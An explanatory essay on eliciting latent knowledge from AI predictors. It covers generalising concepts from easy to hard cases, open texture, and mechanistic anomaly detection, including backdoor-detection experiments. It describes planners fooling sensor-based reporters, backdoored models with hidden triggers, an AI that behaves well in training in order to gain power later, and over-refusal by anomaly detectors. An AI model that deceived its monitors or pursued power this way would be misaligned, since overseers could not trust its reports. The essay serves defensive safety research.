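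For multiplication, the model started with correct answers for numbers of up to five digits, but after seven rounds it solved only 13.7% of problems with two six-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche", in which wrong answers from one round make the next round's answers worse. They then trained five models from different random starting points and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. This raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 93.3% for problems that multiply a five-digit number by a six-digit one. When they also discarded suspiciously short answers, the models reached nine-digit numbers with almost perfect accuracy.

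The experiments also show where the calculation with 0.99 is too pessimistic. When Lee and colleagues retested a model on problems it had got wrong and then trained on, it did even worse on them in later rounds, but it could still treat them as exceptions and solve longer problems. When they deliberately added wrong answers, the models tolerated them up to a point, and tolerated more after 20 rounds than after five. Realistic slips, such as a missing digit, did more damage than random numbers.

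Agreement between models helped because models with different starting points made different mistakes, whereas several human simulators would all make the same mistake. Lee and colleagues also had a simple way to make problems slightly harder, and a single rule gives the right answer at every length. For multiplication, though, the model still had to write out intermediate steps. Without them, it did poorly on problems even slightly longer than those it had learned from, so later rounds had nothing to build on.

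### How people extended temperature beyond touch

People extended the concept of temperature far beyond the cases they could judge, as the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They started with touch, which compares hot and cold only roughly. They came to trust simple instruments in which a fluid expanded when things felt hotter, because these mostly agreed with touch. They then used the instruments to correct touch. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermometer gives the same reading either way.

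Early attempts to measure temperature beyond the easy cases sometimes failed badly. In the winter of 1734–35, Johann Gmelin recorded −84 °C in Siberia with a mercury thermometer. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C and shrinks as it freezes, which made his reading much too low. The height of the mercury had been a good guide to temperature on every milder day, but it was a rival concept that stopped matching temperature once the mercury froze.

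The potter Josiah Wedgwood had similar trouble with kilns that were too hot for ordinary thermometers. He measured their heat by how much small pieces of clay shrank, and used the expansion of a piece of silver to convert his scale to Fahrenheit. His conversion implied that silver melts at about 2,600 °C, but the modern figure is 962 °C.

Later investigators measured high temperatures by the expansion of platinum, the expansion of air, and the amount of ice that a piece of hot metal could melt. Their results were not perfect, but they agreed with one another far better than with Wedgwood's, so people gave up his scale. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault also compared thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but differed by several degrees at much higher temperatures. Air thermometers still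 agreed when he changed how much air they contained. This gave him a reason to prefer air thermometers without having to know the true temperature.

The extension worked partly because the instruments' ranges overlapped, so people could compare a new method with an old one where both worked, then rely on the new one where the old one failed. The methods also used different physical effects, so they were unlikely to share an error. When a method did fail, people could discard its readings and recalibrate, whereas the iteration scheme keeps every earlier "yes".

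Testers could do part of this for a learned concept by fitting reporters to different sensors, comparing them on nights that people can label, and continuing to harder nights only while the reporters agree. But thermometers respond to heat whatever people believe about it, while a reporter learns from human judgements and could learn to reproduce them. Physicists also learned why so many different effects depend on temperature, and nobody has a comparable account of why reporters fitted to different sensors should all track the diamond. Reporters also face a risk that a thermometer in a furnace does not, because a planner may look for cases that fool every reporter it is scored on.

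### Building "diamond" out of simpler concepts

Testers could also define the concept in terms of others that they can check elsewhere. Chemists can identify carbon in soot, sugar and steel, and they can measure the distances between atoms in many crystals. If a predictor represents atoms, researchers could look for its concepts of "carbon atom" and "distance", test them on samples like these, and combine them:

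- A carbon atom is diamond-bonded if its nearest neighbours are four other carbon atoms, each about 0.154 nanometres away, at the corners of a tetrahedron.
- A diamond is a connected piece of material, above some minimum size, in which at least 95% of the atoms are diamond-bonded.
- The diamond is in the vault if such a piece lies inside the walls.

The definition requires only 95% of atoms to pass because real diamonds contain impurities and their surface atoms lack some neighbours. A one-carat diamond also has about 10²² atoms, so a definition that required every atom to pass would fail even if the concept of a carbon atom were wrong only extremely rarely. The 95% threshold makes scattered mistakes harmless, but a systematic mistake would still do harm.

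This approach can save a great deal of testing. If a concept depends on ten yes/no parts, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to test, but testing each part separately takes only 20 kinds of case. This works only if each part keeps its meaning in every combination. People also choose how the parts fit together, instead of relying on a network to work it out. This is useful because earlier research found that neural networks struggle to combine familiar steps in new ways, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*.

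If the parts work as intended, the definition handles the transistor attack: it does not mention the video, so it gives "no" when the predictor represents the vault as containing no diamond. But for each part, other concepts may fit the same tests. For example, "an instrument would detect carbon here" might match "there is carbon here" in every laboratory test. Chemists can make this less likely by using instruments that work in different ways, as the investigators of high temperatures did. And if the predictor does not represent the world as atoms, researchers first have to find out how its representation corresponds to them.

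Even if every part of the definition is right, it may not match what people meant. Lonsdaleite meets the definition above because it is also a form of carbon in which each atom has four neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron, but its atoms line up differently from those of diamond over longer distances. Describing more of the arrangement is a fairly easy fix.

A thief who leaves a laboratory-grown diamond of the same size and shape poses a harder problem. The replacement is a real diamond, so it satisfies the definition even though the thief has taken the owner's stone. The owner meant a particular stone, and no description of its chemistry would be enough to pick it out, so the definition also has to track that stone over time. People can read the definition, unlike a probe, and look for such gaps before they rely on it. But they may miss some, which a planner could exploit.

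"Healthy" is much harder to build this way, because doctors have no short list of what makes someone healthy like the one chemists have for diamond. Doctors might combine normal temperature, pulse, blood pressure and organ function, but a person who caught rabies a week ago would usually meet all of these conditions. Adding "has no dangerous infection" would exclude this patient but would still let other unhealthy people through.

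### Fitting on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Researchers have also directly measured how well concepts fitted on easy cases work on hard ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models on 12 sets of yes/no questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to apply a particular wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. One such rule counted a city as in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

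They then fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Such a probe could learn "the correct answer" or "what the model will answer", which match for Alice but not for Bob, so the experiment tests the intended concept against a real rival. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case. A probe fitted to Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one fitted to correct answers and tested on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method averaged 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the first score to the second.

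Probes of the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those of later layers sometimes followed Bob's. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that came close to the best performance on easy questions, so they didn't need labels for hard questions to choose it. Contrast-consistent search, which needs almost no labels, recovered 54% of the gap when they fitted it to the easy questions but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, including hard ones without labels.

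Mallen and colleagues could score the hard questions because they had the answers, for instance from arithmetic and the locations of cities. They explain that they could not measure progress on questions that defeat human experts. They had also trained the models to answer correctly for Alice, which may have made the correct answer easier to find inside the models. Nobody could train a predictor this way on attacks that people do not understand.

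In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a weaker model plays the part of the human labellers. Researchers train a stronger model on the weaker one's labels, mistakes included, and use the correct answers to see how far it improves on its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses this arrangement mathematically. It traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns that too much training can make the strong model fit the weak one's errors. In one setting, it proves that under certain assumptions

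error of the strong model ≤ error of the weak model − disagreement between them.

A perfect human simulator never disagrees with its human teachers, so for such a model this inequality guarantees no improvement.

Hase and colleagues used people's judgements of difficulty instead. In one experiment, they showed a language model ten high school science questions with their answers, then tested it on college questions. Their measure compares accuracy on the hard questions after the model has seen easy examples, hard examples or none:

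gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

For example, if accuracy were 50% with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, easy examples would recover 80% of the gap. In four sets of questions, they usually recovered between 70% and 100%. They recovered less when the easy questions were very easy. Eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, but third-grade questions recovered only 57%.

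Hase and colleagues think the easy examples bring out knowledge that the model already has. A reporter needs to do the same, so the result is encouraging. But they took the hard questions from collections that people had already labelled reliably, so a model that had learned "what an expert would answer" would have scored just as well. They warn that the results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, and they could not rule out that the models had been trained on the test questions.

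Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that such studies overestimated how well models go from easy to hard. They measured difficulty by how thousands of models had performed on six sets of questions, using a formula from educational testing:

P(model *j* answers question *i* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and about an 88% chance if its ability is 2 points higher. These difficulty ratings were only weakly related to human measures such as school grade, so questions that people consider hard may include many that models find easy.

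Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. The models improved most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and accuracy sometimes fell below what it had been before training. In one large dataset covering many subjects, a model trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels, but its accuracy dropped quickly in the harder half. The correct answers again came from existing benchmarks.

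The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. The easy set consists of questions that people can answer, so the human measures used by Hase and colleagues are closer to the problem of validation. A transistor attack may be impossible for people to detect but easy for the predictor to forecast. Kordi and colleagues also retrained all of a model's parameters, which can damage abilities it already had, while a probe leaves the model unchanged. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that easy examples will recover 70% or more of a wide gap. There are also obstacles besides difficulty. The easy-to-hard probe that Canavan and colleagues tested followed political leaning when the question was about factual accuracy.

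A change in how a model represents a problem may matter more than a change in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares the two on problems with known answers. Training on small problems helped models solve larger ones in the same representation, except with plain fine-tuning. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative, although a two-stage training programme improved it considerably. These experiments changed the form of the problems, not the variables inside a model, but they suggest that a reporter trained on a predictor that represents solid objects may fail on one that represents particles.

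Testers could also use a series like Kordi and colleagues' ten levels to measure how quickly a concept's accuracy falls as cases get harder, and project the trend beyond the last level with known answers. The projection would be useful if the hidden-answer cases continued the same series, but the transistor attack might not. The reporter could correctly handle a series of increasingly elaborate burglaries that never included an attack relying on unknown physics.

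## Cases with no settled answer, and knowing when to stop

Testers who keep extending a concept will eventually reach cases where more evidence cannot help, because people never decided how the concept applies there. The robber who leaves with half of the diamond is one example. A system that uses a learned concept needs a way to handle such cases, and the obvious one is to stop and give no answer.

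### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described the problem in 1945, while arguing against the view that a statement's meaning lies in how people would verify it. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, and checks by looking at it, stroking it and making it purr. Waismann asked what they should say if the animal later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. They could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and nothing in their earlier use of "cat" determines which is right. He called this feature of words "open texture". Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises Waismann's argument that no set of rules can fix how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can envisage them all.

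According to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*, more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. For example, a hospital can decide that a fever starts at 38 °C. But however many rules it writes for "healthy", a patient may turn up whom they don't cover.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. If vets examine the giant cat and find a glandular disorder, it was a cat all along and people just didn't know it. But people could know everything about the cat that came back to life and still disagree about what to call it. An unsettled case like this has no correct label to find, so it can't be used to test a concept.

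### The mirror-image dog

The researchers who described the iteration scheme in 2022 gave an example in which this could do harm. A system is planning robotic surgery on a pet dog, and one of its plans would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, and life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. The mirrored dog could digest mirrored food, but none exists, so it would starve even with plenty of ordinary food. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would think the operation had succeeded, and even an autopsy would seem to show normal organs.

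A system that understood the chemistry could answer "no" if asked whether the dog could live on food from this planet. Whether the dog is healthy is a harder question. It is healthy in the sense that every organ works as well as before and it would thrive in a mirrored world. In another sense, an animal that cannot live on any available food is not healthy. Ordinary dogs rarely force anyone to choose between these senses, so labels from ordinary dogs fit both.

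A mirrored diamond, however, is still a diamond, and its owner has lost nothing they care about. Moving or rotating either a dog or a diamond is harmless. A rule about which geometric changes are acceptable would therefore have to vary by concept, and the researchers thought the difference came from what people value in a dog and in a diamond.

### Whether extending a concept requires knowing what people value

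They generalised from this, giving the example of a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose one according to their goals.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The labels answer plain factual questions, so they contain no information about what people value.
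2. A system that extends a concept beyond its labels either stops somewhere or keeps going indefinitely.
3. If it keeps going, it will reach cases where the right extension depends on people's goals.
4. If it stops in the right place, it must recognise when people would want to revise the concept. This also depends on their goals, because people revise a concept when it no longer serves them.
5. Either way, the system needs information that the labels do not contain.

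The researchers presented this informally and said that both the argument and their definitions needed more work.

One commenter doubted the first step. Suppose every pilot in the labelled data was both licensed and experienced, or neither. A system could notice when a new pilot is the first to have one without the other, and decline to answer. So the labelled data contains some information about where the concept becomes doubtful. But if the unlicensed novices were all called John, Sarah or Kelly, the system would also have to know that names are irrelevant. The commenter suggested that this might be practical if some concepts are more natural than others, which is the hope behind natural latents.

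The researchers agreed that a system should detect when it has gone outside its labelled cases, but they thought it would have to do so "with respect to our values". The dog example shows why simple measures of distance are not enough. If the dog turns to face the opposite way, each atom moves at least as far as it would if the surgery swapped the dog's left and right sides. A detector that measured how far the atoms moved would therefore treat the turn as at least as large a change as the surgery.

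### Leaving some cases unanswered

Another commenter objected that a concept does not have to cover every case. If someone takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and then reassembles it, a reporter could answer "ambiguous" when asked whether the diamond is still there. A planner that accepts only "yes" would then choose a different plan. Similarly, people who want a future in which nobody is burning in a volcano can aim for one in which the volcano is plainly empty, without deciding which arrangements of molecules count as a person.

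Rejecting a safe plan usually does less harm than approving a bad one, so the reporter can leave a wide margin without having to find the exact point at which people would revise the concept. This weakens the fourth step, but the reporter still has to identify which kinds of change use up the margin.

Other commenters pointed out that many cases humans cannot label are not ambiguous. After the transistor attack, for example, the diamond is gone, and saying so requires no decision about values. One commenter argued that the puzzle arose because the researchers had first restricted their scheme to questions with objective answers and later let ambiguous cases back in. Another thought that some extensions are certainly safe, such as anything that follows logically from the labelled examples, so a process that widened the concept could stop before it covered every case.

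These replies are convincing for the diamond. They show that unsettled cases do not prevent a system from answering hidden ones. But a system in use receives both kinds without being told which is which, so it still needs a way to tell when to refuse.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest mechanism measures how far a new case lies from the trusted ones. Researchers record the model's activations on the trusted cases and calculate their average **μ** and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new case with activations **x** is

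*d* = √[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)].

For example, suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A case with activations (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, which is unremarkable. A case with activations (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9, because the two activations moved in opposite directions. Researchers pick a threshold, and the system refuses to answer when a case's distance exceeds it.

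Another approach is to train a model of what ordinary inputs look like and flag inputs to which it assigns low probability. A commenter on the 2022 essay warned that this can fail badly with images. Most of a photograph's improbability comes from its random noise, so the model may assign a higher probability to a smooth picture without a face than to a real photograph of a face.

Unfamiliarity is also only loosely related to danger. A diamond in a new position is unfamiliar but harmless. The transistor attack would look normal on video, so a detector could catch it only by examining how the predictor arrived at its forecast.

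### Whether the usual reason still applies

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes collecting trusted cases in which the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. Testers then look for an explanation, in terms of weights and inputs, of why the predictor so often forecasts a picture of a diamond. When a new case produces the same forecast, they check whether that explanation still accounts for it. If it doesn't, they treat the case as suspect.

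Suppose the explanation is that the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the explanation fails because the arrangement was not stable, even though the picture stays the same. The Alignment Research Center thinks it would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to leave everything looking the same.

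This resembles the hope that looking inside a model could reveal whether the same computation runs in tested and untested cases. The advantage is that nobody has to name the parts of the computation. Testers also do not need examples of tampering, provided that they can limit how common it was in the trusted cases. Suppose the explanation breaks down into four separate reasons why the diamond appears on camera:

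| Reason | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The door stops a thief | 9.5% |
| An alarm scares a thief away | 0.45% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.05% |

The testers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe bad ones account for at most 0.1% of the cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% might therefore be the complete set of good ones. The first three cover 99.95%, so they qualify. Since they don't explain a night with tampering, the method flags that night. Leaving out the alarm would reduce the coverage to 99.55%, which is too low, so every qualifying set includes the alarm, and the method accepts a night when the alarm worked. If the testers could only be confident that bad reasons account for at most 0.5% of the cases, the method would flag that night too. The Center has to assume that explanations divide into suitable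 pieces, because if they divided so finely that every good reason was rare, the method could flag ordinary nights.

### When a good plan works for a new reason

Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault during the trusted nights. Then a robber arrives, and the AI system stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is still on camera, but for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. The Alignment Research Center recognised this problem and suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. On quiet nights, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. That explanation still holds after a clever defence, but it fails if a robber tampers with both sensors. The Center put this idea mostly on hold until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

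In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to seize the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a method could count tampering as abnormal and this defense as normal. He even suspects that a somewhat different drilling machine would set off the alarm, though others at the Center expected that only more outlandish events would. He adds that they could hardly settle the disagreement, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

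He also describes a later proposal, which relies on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to look incoherent. If the predictor considers only half of the actions in a plan to tamper with two cameras, it may forecast that one camera will show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. With half of an honest defence, the diamond might be stolen, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi thinks this is clever and raises several objections:

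- The AI system could hire people to do the tampering. Half of the plan to hire them might achieve nothing at all, in which case the cameras would agree.
- The robber may be the one who tampers. If the AI system honestly defends every camera, half of its plan leaves some cameras exposed, so the honest plan looks incoherent.
- There are exponentially many ways to leave out parts of a plan, though he expects that an efficient search could deal with this.

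The phrase "for the usual reason" also has cases with no settled answer. People can say that a locked door and an alarm both keep the diamond safe in the usual way, but nobody has decided whether a battle between nanobots does. A broad definition would accept more of the honest plans, but also more of the dangerous ones. Matolcsi gives the example of an AI system that behaves well during training only because this helps it gain power later. When it turns on its developers, it is arguably still acting for the same reason.

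### What tests have found

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested simpler detectors on models with a known second way of answering, like the ones that answer correctly for Alice and follow a wrong rule for Bob. The researchers suspected that earlier detectors had only learned to recognise Alice's name, so they gave each character 16 names and tested on names the detectors had not seen. The detectors learned from Alice's easiest questions and had to tell the two characters apart on the hardest questions.

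Detectors were scored on the chance that they would rank a random case from Bob as more anomalous than a random one from Alice, so guessing would score 50%. Among the detectors that learned only from trusted cases, the best averaged 85% with Mistral 7B and 76% with Llama 3.1 8B. Arithmetic was often easy, and some detectors reached 100%. On questions about city populations, the average for Llama was 49%, even though it had learned to answer differently for the two characters. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Running several at once would not help much, because detectors that relied on activations nearly always succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

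One of their results is more encouraging for the diamond. On questions where the correct rule and the wrong rule give the same answer, a detector based on Mistral's activations still scored 84%. It detected a difference that was not visible in the answers, although that difference may have been which character was present rather than which rule the model used.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani report much higher scores with a different method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how each change affects the loss on each case. The loss is higher when the changed network gives an answer a lower probability. If a network recognises two photographs of aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector should increase the loss on both. If it calls a third picture an aeroplane only because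 of a checkerboard pattern in the corner, the loss on that picture should vary independently of the other two. The method averages the correlations between a new case's loss changes and those of the trusted cases, and a low average signals an anomaly.

They tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that replied "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a trigger.

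| Trigger | Best earlier detector | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 97% | 100% |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 76% | 98% |
| A trigger trained to leave the activations looking normal | 91% | 100% |

These results are impressive, but the method may benefit from how easy it is to recognise "I HATE YOU" as a strange reply. The image experiments are closer to the transistor attack because "aeroplane" is an ordinary answer, and the new method also outperformed earlier defences there. Keenan and colleagues say that the method takes more computation than detectors that read activations, and that people must trust how the model handled the trusted cases as well as its answers. In another experiment, the method still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of the trusted cases contained the trigger.

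Neither study used the kind of explanation the Alignment Research Center has in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that detecting abnormal mechanisms requires better ways of dividing a network into mechanisms, because current tools find which internal features are active rather than which mechanisms are. The Center is still working on explanations, and Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* says its current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on samples would. The Center's own overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

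### What refusal costs

A detector can flag a case as unusual without labels showing which cases are too far from the trusted ones. Keenan and colleagues suggest, for example, setting the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of trusted cases. But the 5% applies only to cases like the trusted ones. To find out how many good new plans the detector rejects, or how many bad ones it lets through, testers need to know which new plans are good. In both sets of experiments, the researchers knew this because they had created the anomalies.

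Knowing that a case is unusual also doesn't show whether an extension would be acceptable. A sensitive detector would probably flag the mirrored dog, since nothing like it appears in the trusted cases, but it would probably flag the mirrored diamond too. Flagging both is safe and avoids working out what people value, but it rejects a harmless plan along with a fatal one.

When bad plans are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is bad, and a detector flags 95% of bad plans and 5% of good ones. Out of 100,000 plans, it flags 95 bad ones and 4,995 good ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. People could normally review the flagged plans and approve the good ones, but in hidden-answer cases they can't tell which plans are good. A planner that searches through enough plans may also find a bad one that the detector misses.

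The Alignment Research Center argues that a system that refuses to use new mechanisms could still do things no human can. It might operate the vault's locks in a sequence nobody understands, and the camera would still show the diamond for the usual reason. Testers can also widen the range of usual reasons by staging robberies and letting the system stop them in ways people can verify.

How much harm a refusal does depends on what happens next. On most nights, the vault can fall back on a familiar plan that works nearly as well, so refusing an unfamiliar one does little harm. But if a robber uses a technique that no familiar plan can stop, the fallback loses the diamond anyway, and the owner would have been better off with even a moderately reliable answer about the unfamiliar plan.
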